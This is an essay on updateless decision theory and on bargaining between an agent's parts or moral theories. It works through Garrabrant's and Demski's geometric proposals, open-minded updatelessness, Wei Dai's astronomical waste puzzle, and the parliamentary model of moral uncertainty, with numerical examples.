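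He first argues that the choice of the privileged point is arbitrary, since any description of a decision could start earlier. If each agent's privileged point is its own first choice, the problem can return. Suppose Alice decides after heads and Bob after tails, and neither has made a choice before. Each then chooses the equal option. Starting from the beginning of time avoids this, but then some people might never have been born, and it is doubtful that anyone has a level of well-being in a history without them.

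For an updateless agent, the arbitrary choice is which prior to start from. Two updateless agents can still fail together if their priors already account for the coin, just as Alice and Bob fail when they use their first choices. The problem of people who might not exist doesn't affect local parts. The part that prefers playing in world 5 has a definite utility under every policy and doesn't need a level of well-being in the other worlds.

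The second objection is that the resolute view abandons the reason for giving priority to the worse off. After heads, the agent can give both people 10, but it gives Alice 14 and Bob 7. Gustafsson thinks it would be strange to justify this by expectations from before the toss, because the agent now knows how the coin landed. A defender of bargaining can say that Bob gets 7 on heads in exchange for 14 on tails. This is a good answer if Bob cares about both worlds, but if he cares only about the one he is in, he gets nothing in exchange.

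Now suppose that Alice and Bob both have local preferences. There are then four parts, one for each person after each coin result. The four-way product is 100 × 100 if the agent always chooses the equal option and 98 × 98 if it always chooses the unequal one. So an updateless agent chooses the equal option after all, and both people again expect 10 instead of 10.5. The agent can answer that no alternative is better for all four parts, since always choosing the unequal option would harm Bob's part after heads and Alice's after tails. But this answer works only if the four parts, rather than the two people, count as the parties.

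In the five-world example, the agent could also do more good than under Garrabrant's solution, and have more leisure in total, by moving leisure to low-leverage worlds. If the wish to play is a single party whose welfare is its expected hours of play, the updateless agent is rejecting a plan that is better for every party. If the wish to play is five separate parties, one in each world, the plan is worse for some of them, so Gustafsson's principle doesn't apply.

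## What happens if each part can refuse the bargain?

A party to a bargain can refuse any deal that leaves it worse off than walking away, which limits what the others can ask of it. When an agent multiplies its parts' utilities, this limit is represented by the disagreement point, the outcome from which each part's gain is measured. Garrabrant uses the outcome with no good done and no play. The agent would reach that outcome only by pressing neither button, which is not what would happen if the parts failed to agree.

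Suppose each play part also enjoys something that no policy can affect, worth half as much to it as playing all the time. Its utility is now 1.5 − xᵢ instead of 1 − xᵢ. It ranks policies and lotteries exactly as before, but an agent that multiplies utilities changes its policy a great deal. Wherever it divides its time, the condition for the best policy is now i(1.5 − xᵢ) = S/10. If the agent works full time in worlds 3, 4 and 5, this gives

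x₁ = 1.5 − S/10, x₂ = 1.5 − S/20 and S = x₁ + 2x₂ + 12,

so S = 13.75 and the work shares are (0.125, 0.8125, 1, 1, 1). In world 3 the condition asks for a work share of about 1.04, so full-time work there is right, and the same goes for worlds 4 and 5. Three play parts get nothing in their own worlds, which is what Garrabrant took as a sign of exploitation. The product no longer protects them, because a part with no leisure now has a utility of 0.5 instead of zero.

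Smaller changes also matter, and a change in the other direction helps the play parts.

| Added to each play part's utility | Leisure in worlds 1 to 5 | Total good |
|---|---|---|
| −1/6 | 1, 0.58, 0.44, 0.38, 0.33 | 8.33 |
| 0 | 1, 0.50, 0.33, 0.25, 0.20 | 10 |
| 1/4 | 1, 0.38, 0.17, 0.06, 0 | 12.5 |
| 1/2 | 0.88, 0.19, 0, 0, 0 | 13.75 |

The weights are the same in every row, so an agent can choose its weights carefully and still determine the outcome by where it sets the zeros. It therefore needs a reason for setting them there.

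### The separate split as a fallback

One natural choice for the zero is what each part would get without a deal. In the five-world example, this is the separate split, in which the agent works two thirds of the time in every world. The play part in world i then accepts a policy only if the work share xᵢ is at most 2/3, and the world-saving part accepts only if S is at least 10. But if no work share is above 2/3, S can't exceed 15 × 2/3 = 10, so the separate split is the only policy that every part accepts.

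The world-saving part can do better only if the agent works more in some world. The play part in that world would refuse, because it doesn't value leisure in other worlds. Garrabrant's solution therefore requires that the play parts in worlds 4 and 5 have no veto.

With a single nonlocal play part, the best policy is still (0, 0, 1, 1, 1) under the same fallback. The parts start from 10 units of good and 5/3 of leisure, and the agent maximises (S − 10)^(2/3) × (L − 5/3)^(1/3). The best policy adds 2 units of good and 1/3 of leisure.

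The bargain in this example fails even if a part that refuses leaves alone instead of cancelling the whole deal. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* notes that in teams of more than two agents, the first and second may want to work together without the third, but it assumes for simplicity that any disagreement sends everyone off alone. Suppose instead that the play part in world 5 leaves with its third of the time there and the others keep bargaining, measuring their utilities from zero as Garrabrant does. The play parts in worlds 3 and 4 would get leisure of about 0.32 and 0.24, so they would do better to leave too. The remaining bargain over worlds 1 and 2 would bring total good to about 9.2, so the world-saving part would rather leave and have its 10.

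### Puppies and rainbows

Demski gives every party a veto in *Geometric UDT* (2025). His parties are hypotheses about what the agent should value, and their fallback is the policy an updateful agent would choose. He divides the prior into hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on, and selects the policy π that maximises

Π [E(u | Hᵢ, π) − E(u | Hᵢ, π_b)].

E(u | Hᵢ, π) is the expected utility of π if Hᵢ is true, and π_b is the updateful fallback policy. Each bracket is one hypothesis's gain from the bargain. Demski leaves some freedom in how to define π_b. It could follow an updateful version of evidential decision theory, or use Thompson sampling, which means picking a hypothesis at random with its updated probability and acting as if it were true. Either way, a hypothesis gains control as the evidence for it grows. Demski says he uses Nash's product mostly out of habit and that other bargaining rules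 might work.

His example is a machine built to serve human values. Its builders have narrowed those values down to puppies or rainbows, at even odds. Three seconds after being switched on, the machine will know which. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. The wrong choice is worth nothing.

In the first version, each hypothesis cares only about the world where it is true. In the second, both hypotheses are nosy neighbours and care equally about both worlds. *Geometric UDT* gives these expected utilities.

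| Policy | Own world only | Both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what humans value | 95 | 95 |
| Make the opposite | 0 | 95 |

In the first version, an ordinary updateless agent learns what humans value and provides it. In the second, it makes rainbows even after discovering that humans value puppies.

Suppose each of the two nosy hypotheses can refuse any change that leaves it worse off than under the updateful policy, which gives the rainbow hypothesis 100 and the puppy hypothesis 90. If the machine used a tenth of the puppy world for rainbows, the rainbow hypothesis would gain 10 and the puppy hypothesis would lose 9, so the puppy hypothesis would refuse. Every other change also hurts one of them or leaves both where they were. The machine therefore doesn't make rainbows everywhere, which is the result Demski intended.

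However, the rule does not quite tell the machine to make what humans value. Making the opposite also produces one world of rainbows and one of puppies, so the hypotheses get the same 100 and 90, and the product of gains is zero either way. Anyone who thinks the machine should obviously not give puppies to people who want rainbows has to conclude that the hypotheses are less nosy than the example assumes.

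### A case with something to trade

Demski pictures the hypotheses trading favours, with the puppy side making some rainbows in return for puppies. With his numbers, such a trade can't benefit both sides, because making a puppy means giving up the same number of rainbows in both worlds. Both sides can gain in the following constructed example. Let R be the world where humans value rainbows and P the world where they value puppies, again at even odds. World R can yield 200 rainbows or 180 puppies, and world P can yield 400 rainbows or 90 puppies. Both hypotheses are nosy, so the rainbow hypothesis assigns one unit of utility to each rainbow in either world, and the puppy hypothesis does the same for puppies.

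| Policy | Rainbow hypothesis | Puppy hypothesis | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rainbows | 600 | 0 | 300 |
| Updateful: rainbows in R, puppies in P | 200 | 90 | 145 |
| Exchange: puppies in R, rainbows in P | 400 | 180 | 290 |
| Always puppies | 0 | 270 | 135 |

Maximising expected value favours rainbows everywhere, which leaves the puppy hypothesis with nothing. The bargain selects the exchange, which doubles what each hypothesis would get from the updateful policy. The rainbow hypothesis gains 200 and the puppy hypothesis gains 90, for a product of 18,000. Mixed policies give a smaller product. If the agent turned a tenth of world R back to rainbows, the gains would be 220 and 72, and if it turned a tenth of world P back to puppies, they would be 160 and 99. The product is 15,840 in both cases.

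The bargain loses only 10 of the 300 units that maximising expected value would give, and both hypotheses get a substantial share. But whichever world turns out to be real, the people in it see none of what they value. If R is real, its people live among puppies, and their only benefit is 400 rainbows in a world that doesn't exist. This is a good deal if their preference is fully nosy, but a terrible one if they really care only about their own world. If both hypotheses were local, each would refuse any departure from the updateful policy, and the agent would make rainbows in R and puppies in P.

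### Honest and fair priors

In the constructed case, the agent's starting prior (its honest prior) gives each hypothesis a probability of one half. The bargain maximises expected utility under a different prior, which Demski calls fair.

We can find the fair prior the way we found the supporting weights in the five-world example, by dividing each hypothesis's weight by its gain. The weights are equal here, so the fair probabilities of the rainbow and puppy hypotheses are in the ratio 1/200 to 1/90, which makes them 9/29 (about 31%) and 20/29 (about 69%). Under this prior, the exchange scores about 248, making either only rainbows or only puppies scores 186, and the updateful policy scores 124. The exchange is also the best policy for any other probability of rainbows between about 18% and 47%.

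This is why Demski calls his agent rational by the standards of expected utility theory. It is still updateless, because it never updates the fair prior. It is not optimal by its honest prior, but he thinks this is worth it because the honest prior can lead the agent to ignore the correct values completely "even in the face of overwhelming evidence".

The argument works for an agent that bargains once, adopts the fair prior and keeps it. It doesn't show that the bargaining itself follows a single prior. If puppies become ten times easier to make in both worlds, R can yield 1,800 and P can yield 900. Bargaining still leads to the exchange, but the fair probability of the rainbow hypothesis rises from 31% to 82%, and the exchange is uniquely best only if that probability is between about 69% and 90%. The fair probability changes even though nobody has learned anything about what humans value,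 so it is hard to interpret as a belief.

The contrast Demski draws with Garrabrant on this point is therefore weaker than it first looks. Garrabrant's policy also maximises a weighted sum fitted to the choice at hand, and Demski's product would violate the axioms too if an agent used it to rank all lotteries.

### Is always making rainbows simply correct?

A reader of *Geometric UDT* accepted the nosy version of the example and agreed with its answer, that the machine should make rainbows because they take fewer resources. If the value of an outcome under each hypothesis doesn't depend on which world is real, the machine has no reason to find out which one is. The reader suspected that the answer looks wrong because the example leaves out something real people want, which is to follow a good process for working out what to value. A well-built machine would follow that process too.

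Demski replied that "50% rainbows, 50% puppies" may be the best description of what people want, or it may express uncertainty about their true values. In the first case, he agrees that the machine should make rainbows. In the second, he said, the best outcome is whatever satisfies their true values, and Geometric UDT comes close to it if the machine learns well. The reader answered that the assumption of nosiness makes this distinction irrelevant, since people who would impose their values on both worlds gain nothing on average from a machine that adapts to them.

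Demski answers that people know Geometric UDT is better by their true values, whatever those are, but his own numbers don't support this. If humans value rainbows, making rainbows everywhere gives them 200 and Geometric UDT gives them 100. If they value puppies, making rainbows everywhere gives them 0 and Geometric UDT gives them 90. Geometric UDT guarantees that they do no worse than under the updateful policy, whichever values are true, but it beats making rainbows everywhere only if they value puppies.

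That guarantee may still be worth having. Demski calls the all-rainbow policy an avoidable catastrophe for people who turn out to love puppies. He compares his approach to frequentist statistics, which looks for methods that perform acceptably whatever the truth is. He also suggests a defence based on Knightian uncertainty, where an agent can't assign probabilities. Neither defence will persuade someone who is content to maximise expected value.

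The reader's case also has a weak point, because it assumes that a unit of utility under the rainbow hypothesis is worth the same as one under the puppy hypothesis. If the puppy hypothesis counted each puppy twice as much, always making puppies would score 180 and always making rainbows would score 100. People unsure whether they value puppies or rainbows may be unable to say which scale is right, but the bargain doesn't require them to.

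Another reader proposed that the machine should aim to make its own output match the values it observes, instead of whatever is right across all worlds. With this local preference, an updateless machine would learn in the ordinary way. But it would also ignore what people want for other worlds, so it would serve them well only if Demski is wrong to suspect that human values are nosy.

### Open-minded updatelessness

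Demski presents Geometric UDT as a worked-out form of an idea from *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023). In that paper, Macé, Clifton and Kollin asked what an updateless agent should do when it thinks of a possibility that its prior left out. Conditioning on evidence can't help, because the prior assigns no probability to a possibility the agent hadn't conceived of.

The example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each can swerve or dare. Alice's opponent predicts her policy perfectly and moves first. She gets 0 if she dares and the opponent swerves, −1 if she swerves after the opponent dares, and −10 if they crash. A normal opponent swerves if Alice's policy is to dare whatever happens, so she adopts that policy. She hasn't thought of a "crazy" opponent, who dares against everyone.

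When her opponent dares, Alice realises that such people exist. A closed-minded updateless agent sticks to its plan and crashes, while an open-minded one works out what prior it should have started with, given what it can now conceive of, and follows the policy that would have been best under that prior. If the crazy type has probability p, always daring is worth −10p. Swerving whenever the opponent dares is worth −1, since a normal opponent will foresee it and dare as well. Alice should therefore swerve if p is above 0.1. If she treats the two types as equally likely, always daring is worth −5 and swerving is worth −1.

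Because she is open-minded, a normal opponent can dare just to make her think of the crazy type, and she then gets −1 where a closed-minded agent would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both follow the policy that is best by its revised prior and protect itself from opponents who exploit the revision. They prefer the first, because they think the second puts too much weight on avoiding exploitation.

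Demski took up the idea in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), but he worried about priors that contain too much. An agent that has to learn about the world needs a broad prior, and a broad prior includes strange worlds. His example is a prior that gives a 50% chance to Lizard World, whose inhabitants richly reward any agent whose policy matches updateful decision theory. If the reward is large enough, an updateless agent on Earth will refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, despite excellent evidence that Lizard World isn't real. Demski asked whether hypotheses could bargain over the policy, so that a fair prior would concede little to worlds that are "too greedy". He left a sensible version of the bargain as an open problem, which Geometric UDT is meant to solve.

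Geometric UDT solves only part of the lizard problem. Let Earth and Lizard World be the two hypotheses, with both sides of Omega's coin belonging to Earth. The fallback is the updateful policy, which the lizards reward. Paying Omega would lose that reward, so the Lizard World hypothesis vetoes the payment. Now suppose the lizards instead reward agents that burn their savings on Earth. An updateful agent on Earth wouldn't do this, and Lizard World has nothing to offer Earth in exchange, so the Earth hypothesis vetoes the burning. Geometric UDT stops a strange hypothesis from forcing new sacrifices but lets it block any departure from a fallback it already rewards.

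The proposal also covers less than the original idea. In the discussion of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, someone who co-wrote the 2023 work explained that they had meant two kinds of revision, one prompted by new possibilities and the other by reflection on how to set priors. Geometric UDT bears on the second, since Demski thinks uncertainty about values can be restated as uncertainty about which prior is correct. Its hypotheses must already be in the prior to bargain, so the crazy driver is left out until Alice has thought of him. LessWrong's summary page, *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, describes the common aim more loosely, as letting some probabilities change without fully updating on evidence.

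### Opposed hypotheses, double losses and divisions

Demski himself points out that two hypotheses with opposite aims can stop the bargain from working. For example, the constructed case might also include one hypothesis on which a certain lamp should be on and another on which it should be off. Exchanging puppies for rainbows doesn't affect the lamp, so the four gains are 200, 90, 0 and 0, and their product is zero. The updateful policy also gives a product of zero, so the rule ranks the two equally, even though the exchange helps two hypotheses and hurts none. Changing the lamp can't help, because one of the lamp hypotheses would refuse.

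The obvious repair, which lets the exchange go through, is to leave out of the product any hypothesis that cannot gain from an acceptable policy, while keeping its veto. But if the lamp hypotheses were only almost opposed and could each gain a tiny amount, they would return to the product with full influence, since doubling a tiny gain counts as much as doubling a large one. And if every hypothesis has an exact opposite, no policy can improve on the fallback for one hypothesis without doing worse for another. Demski expects this to be common when machine learning generates the hypotheses. He suggests bargaining only within a "winning coalition" that very probably includes the correct human values, but this gives up the guarantee for every hypothesis outside the coalition.

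Double losses are a problem here too, because two negative gains multiply to a positive score. In the constructed case, an agent that made nothing would give the hypotheses gains of −200 and −90. Their product is 18,000, the same score as the exchange. A reader of *Geometric UDT* noticed that the formula can favour policies that make both hypotheses lose. Unless the agent first discards these policies, as *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* requires, the formula doesn't give the hypotheses the guarantee Demski claims for it.

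How the agent divides its prior into hypotheses is a harder problem. Suppose it lists the rainbow hypothesis three times, under descriptions that differ only in a detail nobody cares about. The rainbow gain then appears three times in the product, and the agent turns an eighth of world R back to rainbows, which changes the result from (400, 180) to (425, 157.5). Demski's alternative formula, which raises each gain to the power of the hypothesis's probability, prevents this. The same reader objected that unlikely hypotheses would get too much weight if gains were smaller than 1. This is mistaken, because changing the unit can make those gains larger than 1 without changing which policy the agent chooses.

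Probability weights don't specify which worlds belong to the same hypothesis, though, and that grouping can determine what the agent does. If all the worlds form a single hypothesis, its gain is the only factor, so the agent maximises expected utility by its honest prior and makes rainbows everywhere. In counterfactual mugging, under the grouping in *Coherent Care*, an agent may refuse Omega when heads and tails are separate, but it doesn't have to. In this bargain it must refuse, because the tails hypothesis has a veto and the heads hypothesis has nothing to offer it in return, as Demski observed in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*.

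## Should an agent keep bargains it would have made before learning its world?

An updateless agent pays Omega even though it never signed a contract, because agreeing to pay was the best policy before the coin landed. In 2014 Wei Dai noticed that similar reasoning might imply that a person should stop caring about the far future. His puzzle concerns astronomical waste, the loss of all the good lives that could exist if the resources of space were used to support them. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* lists the puzzle alongside the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper of that name.

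### Tom and Eve

People once thought the universe might support unlimited computation. When Dai wrote, the best guess was that it could support only about 10^120 operations before life and computation became impossible. He imagines two people a few years earlier, when the question was still open. Tom is a total utilitarian, who wants to maximize total well-being and counts the distant future almost as heavily as the present. Eve is an egoist who cares mainly about her own near future. Both think it equally likely that the universe is small, with 10^120 operations, or vast, with at least 3^^^3. That number is a tower of powers of 3 with more than seven trillion levels.

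They could agree that Tom will give Eve everything he owns, $1 million, if the universe is small, and Eve will give Tom $100,000 if it is vast. On average, Eve gains $450,000 and Tom loses the same amount. Tom should still accept if a dollar does more than ten times as much good in the vast universe as in the small one, and by his standards it does incomparably more.

Dai then treats Tom's and Eve's views as competing moral theories within one person who is unsure which is right. Bostrom and Toby Ord had proposed a parliamentary model for such people, in which each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* describes an extra device in which the delegates act as if each option's chance of winning were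 its share of the votes, although the option with the most votes actually wins.

A majority has no reason to bargain if it is certain to win every vote. Suppose theory A has 40% of the delegates and theory B has 60%, and they vote on two issues, one worth 10 to A and 1 to B, the other worth 1 to A and 10 to B. Under plain majority rule, B wins both and gets 11. If the delegates instead believe that each side's chance of winning a vote equals its share of delegates, A's delegates expect 4.4 and B's expect 6.6. Both sides then do better by giving way on the issue they care less about, which gives each side 10.

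Delegates like these could also trade votes in one kind of universe for votes in another. Those who care about astronomical waste would have given up their votes in small universes to get more in vast ones. If our universe is small, the delegates who care little about the far future should now be in charge.

Dai found that he still seemed to care about astronomical waste even when he pretended to be certain that the universe was small. He wrote that either his parliament hadn't been active or his delegates hadn't been smart enough to make the deal. He asked whether he should act as if they had made it, and whether they should start making such deals now, since the size of the universe is still uncertain.

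One commenter took the puzzle as a sign that the parliamentary model is wrong. Dai agreed that it had made him more sceptical of the model, but he pointed out that banning trade also has a drawback: a person may then choose one option over another even though none of their moral theories prefers it. He knew of no specific argument against following the updateless reasoning, but he had doubts because the conclusion is counterintuitive, updateless decision theory may be mistaken, and nobody knows exactly what the theory implies for human beings.

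### Does it help if Eve's preference is local?

Eve's preference resembles the wish to play games, so treating it as local might seem to solve the puzzle.

To test this, suppose Tom and Eve are parts of one agent with equal weights, and the two universes are equally likely. Let s be Tom's share of the agent's resources in the small universe and v his share in the vast one. Leverage in the small universe is so low that Tom's utility is almost exactly v. If Eve's preference is nonlocal, her utility is (1 − s) + (1 − v). If it is local, she becomes two parts, each with half her weight, and their utilities are 1 − s and 1 − v.

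| Eve's preference | Disagreement point | Tom's share if small | Tom's share if vast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlocal | Nothing for anyone | 0 | 1 |
| Local | Nothing for anyone | 0 | 2/3 |
| Local | Separate split | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Nonlocal | Separate split | 0 | 3/4 |

In the first row, any share Tom takes in the small universe makes Eve worse off and gains him almost nothing, so s is 0. The agent then maximises v(2 − v), which is highest at v = 1. In the second row, it maximises v^(1/2) × (1 − v)^(1/4), which gives v = 2/3. Splitting Eve's preference by universe therefore protects the Eve in the vast universe, but Tom still has no influence in the small one, so locality alone doesn't remove the puzzle.

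The last two rows measure gains from the separate split, which here gives each side half the resources in each universe. In the third row, the Eve in the vast universe refuses to let v rise above 1/2. Tom would therefore gain nothing by giving up his half of the small universe, so he keeps it. In the fourth row, a single Eve accepts losses in one universe for gains in the other, and the agent maximises (v − 1/2)(1 − v), which gives v = 3/4. Tom's utility rises from 1/2 to 3/4 and Eve's from 1 to 5/4. Tom has influence in the small universe only when Eve is local and each part has a veto.

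Even that result depends on leverage in the small universe being slightly above zero. If it were exactly zero, Tom would have no reason to refuse when Eve asked for his half, and leaving it with him or giving it to her would rank equally under the rule.

Locality matters more when the universes have more similar leverage. With a nonlocal Eve and no veto, Tom loses all his influence in the universe with less leverage, however small the difference. With a local Eve, the general formula for effort leaves him a share there if that universe has more than a third of the other's leverage. If it has half, for example, he gets a quarter of the resources there and five eighths in the other universe. But 10^120 is far less than a third of 3^^^3.

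If Tom's concern were local instead, the deal would fail, as trade between worlds did when the wish to save the world was local. Each side would get half of the resources in both universes, whatever kind of preference Eve has. Dai's reaction may reflect such a concern, since he still cared about waste in our universe even while supposing that universe to be small. But a total utilitarian who counts well-being equally wherever it occurs can't easily avoid the bargain this way.

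Dai later wrote in *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018) that a total utilitarian may not accept the argument from hypothetical deals. He suggests looking for ways our decisions could affect richer universes. For example, someone in such a universe might be simulating ours, and we might persuade them to let us out. In the model, leverage in our universe would then no longer be negligible, so Tom would have a reason to keep some influence here. Dai admits that the reasoning is easy to get wrong and that no experiment could check it, so he recommends improving our civilisation's philosophical competence first.

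The deal still seems to affect how he feels. In a discussion under *Nick Bostrom: How big is the cosmic endowment?*, he writes that he often responds to bad news by thinking that at least we aren't in a much bigger or richer universe. Tom should feel the same way if he has bet on the vast universe and finds himself in the small one.

### Trading influence over people

A later proposal extends these deals from universes to people. Suppose you are unsure between a deontological theory, on which it matters most that you personally break no moral rules, and a theory that adds up the good done by everyone. Before you learn how influential you will be, you settle on a bargain between the two theories, under which you follow the deontological theory if you turn out to be an ordinary person and the adding theory if you become an important leader.

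The proposal illustrates this by assuming that people's impact is log-normally distributed, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The least influential 75% of people then have about 38% of the total impact. If the deontological theory guides this group and the other theory guides the rest, the first gets 75% of what it values and the second gets 62%. Both do better than if each guided everyone half of the time.

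The 38% figure corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1 in the logarithm of impact. With a standard deviation of 2, the same group would have only about 9% of the impact, and the adding theory would gain much more from the exchange. If the theories bargain with equal weights, we can calculate the division exactly. When the standard deviation is 1, the deontological theory gets the least influential 69% of people, and the adding theory gets the remaining 31%, who have 69% of the impact. The division is the same whether we measure the gains from zero or from half each.

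These calculations assume that a deontological theory would accept a leader's broken promise in exchange for many kept promises by ordinary people, which is doubtful. A rule against lying usually forbids a lie even when it would prevent several others, so it resembles a local preference, with a separate claim on each person's conduct. If the bargain treated deontology this way, deontology's influence over leaders would fall in inverse proportion to their leverage but never reach zero. That could mean a leader obeys the rule against lying one day in twenty, which is hardly obeying it at all.

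The trade can also make nonlocal values look indexical. In another of the proposal's examples, a person is unsure whether to be a British or a Korean nationalist. Under a trade between the two theories, the person serves British interests if they are in a position to become a British politician, and Korean interests if they are in a position to become a Korean one. Someone who saw only the result might think the person cared about whichever country they lived in.

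Applying the proposal to the universe as a whole leads back to Dai's puzzle. Theories that add up value would give up influence in finite universes for control of infinite ones, so evidence that our universe is finite should reduce their influence over us. The proposal's reply to the concern that this is fanatical is that these theories would be eager to make the trade. Under the proposal, the parties might also agree to spend heavily on physics to find out whether the universe is finite, since their deal depends on it.

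### Small and grand worlds

If an infinite universe can take away a theory's influence in every finite one, the outcome depends heavily on which possibilities the bargain includes. Suppose there are three equally likely universes, each with vastly more leverage than the one before, and Eve is nonlocal. If the parts bargain only over the two smaller universes, Tom gets everything in the middle one. If they bargain over all three, he gives up all of the middle universe for the largest, even though neither the middle universe nor anyone's values have changed.

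Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small and grand worlds. A "small world" is a description of a decision that leaves out most of what is at stake elsewhere, while a "grand world" covers many decisions at once. Jenny's choices about killing and about her donation are small worlds if her theories settle them separately, and part of a grander world if her theories settle them together.

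Nobody can bargain over every decision at once, so a usable theory needs what Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call small-world consistency, which means giving structurally the same answer under a wide range of small descriptions. The Nash solution lacks this consistency. If Tom and Eve bargain after learning that the universe is small, each gets half, but if they bargain beforehand over both universes, Tom gets nothing in the small one in three of the four cases in the table.

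Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think this problem has no direct counterpart for an agent that maximises expected choiceworthiness, which is the sum of each theory's rating of an option, weighted by the theory's probability. As long as the theories agree that the issues are separate, such an agent can calculate this sum for each decision separately and get the same answer as if it had considered them all together. This is part of why Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer maximising expected choiceworthiness to bargaining.

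But the advantage depends on where the agent gets its scale. Suppose Jenny rescales each theory's ratings to run from 0 to 1. If she does this separately for each decision, both decisions are ties, because each theory's preferred option scores 1 and the other scores 0. If she rescales once across all four combinations of choices, letting two people die and giving the money to reduce extinction risk is clearly best. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt allow that the available options can matter when an agent sets its scale this way. For Tom and Eve, a single scale over both universes makes almost all of Tom's range depend on the vast one. The agent that adds then gives him everything there and nothing in the small universe, so the original puzzle arises without any bargaining.

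A scale that doesn't depend on the options avoids this, but it brings back fanaticism. Tom's theory may place so much value on the happy lives that 10^120 operations could support that he controls everything in both universes, even if the agent thinks his theory is very unlikely.

Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, is more sympathetic to bargaining. He gives each moral theory a share of a person's time and money in proportion to their credence in it. In one example, a student choosing a career and deciding where to donate has 40% credence in a theory that puts reducing existential risk first and 60% in one that puts poverty first. If the student makes the two choices separately, they spend 60% of their career on poverty and 40% on AI safety, and are unlikely to succeed at either. If the theories bargain over both choices together, the student might work full time for one cause and give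 much more money to the other.

A bargain's result can depend on how many choices it covers, which Plant takes as a sign that decisions are complicated and not as an objection in principle. He rightly notes that people who are certain of their moral views also find it hard to plan a life, and in his example the broader bargain is plainly better. But someone with fixed values can often break a plan into separate problems and solve them one at a time, while a bargainer may get a different answer from each way of breaking it up. An agent that leaves the largest possible universe out of its bargain gets a different answer in the middle universe, not just a slightly less accurate one.

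Choosing how far ahead the parliament should decide creates a similar difficulty. One commenter on Dai's puzzle noted that if the parliament decides only the next action, it misses trades between now and later that all its delegates would welcome. If it settles everything in advance, it must also decide what happens when the person learns more about ethics and their credences change. The commenter thought it was probably better to settle everything in advance, with policies for every way the credences might change, but called this even messier.

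Plant also values bargaining because it limits fanaticism. A theory with 1% credence gets about 1% of the resources, no matter how high the stakes would be if it were true. Trade between universes removes this limit where the stakes are highest. Suppose Tom has a weight of 0.01 and the vast universe has a probability of 0.001. Without a veto, he gets all the resources in the vast universe if Eve is nonlocal and about 91% if she is local. He gets nothing in the small universe, where the agent almost certainly lives, so fanaticism does little harm to the agent's other concerns there.

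### Who can enforce the bargain?

A court can hold Tom to a promise he made to another person. Within one person, Plant suggests that the risk of losing later cooperation could replace the court, with moral theories treated as bargainers. Suppose someone has 60% credence in a theory that permits eating meat and 40% in one that considers it seriously wrong. The first theory could insist on meat, but the second might then refuse to cooperate when something more important came up. So the first agrees to a salad and perhaps asks for more charity work in return.

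This depends on the parties meeting again. A theory that is overruled at dinner can be favoured next month in return, but Tom can't collect in the small universe what the agent owes him in the vast one. If he takes back his half after learning that the universe is small, he will face no later penalty. For an updateless agent, the deal holds only because the agent follows a single policy in both universes.

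Garrabrant recognised this weakness in his own solution. In world 5, the agent works more than two thirds of the time, and one reason is that parts of it in other worlds want world 5 saved. He says there might be an argument for the agent to play more, because those parts aren't in world 5 to enforce their preferences.

We can calculate the effect of ignoring absent parts by giving the world-saving part one representative in each world, each with weight 2/15 and each concerned with the total good. If only the parts present in world 5 count, the representative there bargains with a play part of weight 1/15, and the agent works two thirds of the time instead of four fifths. In Dai's small universe, the same rule gives Tom and Eve half each. Ignoring absent parts produces the separate split in both cases, but it favours the play part in world 5 and the utilitarian in the small universe.

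Another reply to Dai questions whether anyone could carry out the vast universe's side of the deal. Devoting much more effort to the far future might lower a person's standard of living so much that they would get less done for years. Suppose nobody can usefully give more than half of their resources to Tom's cause, even in a vast universe. Tom then can't gain anything there compared with the separate split, so he has no reason to give up his half of the small universe. This is a good reason to reject particular deals, but it doesn't apply to someone who could keep both sides.

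A more general solution is for a person to honour only the contracts that their parts would have made in the past if they had had the empirical evidence they have now. Its author worries that internal bargaining otherwise leaves people under the "dead hand" of their past evidence. Suppose an outcome looked unlikely, and an internal bargain gave control of your actions in that outcome to a theory you thought improbable. You then discover that your earlier evidence was misleading and that the outcome has occurred. It seems wrong to follow the improbable theory because of a deal you made when you were misinformed.

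If the evidence now shows that the universe is small, this lets Tom keep his half, because nobody would trade influence in the actual universe for influence in one they knew to be impossible. Jenny could still make a trade between her theories, giving each one more influence over a different decision, because her evidence rules out neither theory. But a contract between Tom and Eve about the size of the universe would lapse as soon as they learned the size, which is when one of them would have to give up influence. Both would know this in advance, so neither could rely on the contract.

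An agent that followed this rule would also refuse to pay Omega after seeing tails. If it applied the rule to all contracts, it would therefore give up updateless choice in the cases where it differs from updateful choice.

The example of misleading evidence doesn't require so much, because an updateless agent bargains by its prior, before it has any evidence to mislead it. It therefore has no special reason to keep a deal that looked good only because of a mistake halfway through its life. The agent would keep the deal between Tom and Eve only if its parts would have made that deal by the prior. Dai's story doesn't establish that they would have, since its even odds describe what people believed a few years before he wrote, after they had learned a good deal of physics. A person applying the argument to themselves has to work out what they would have thought about the size of the universe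 before learning any physics.
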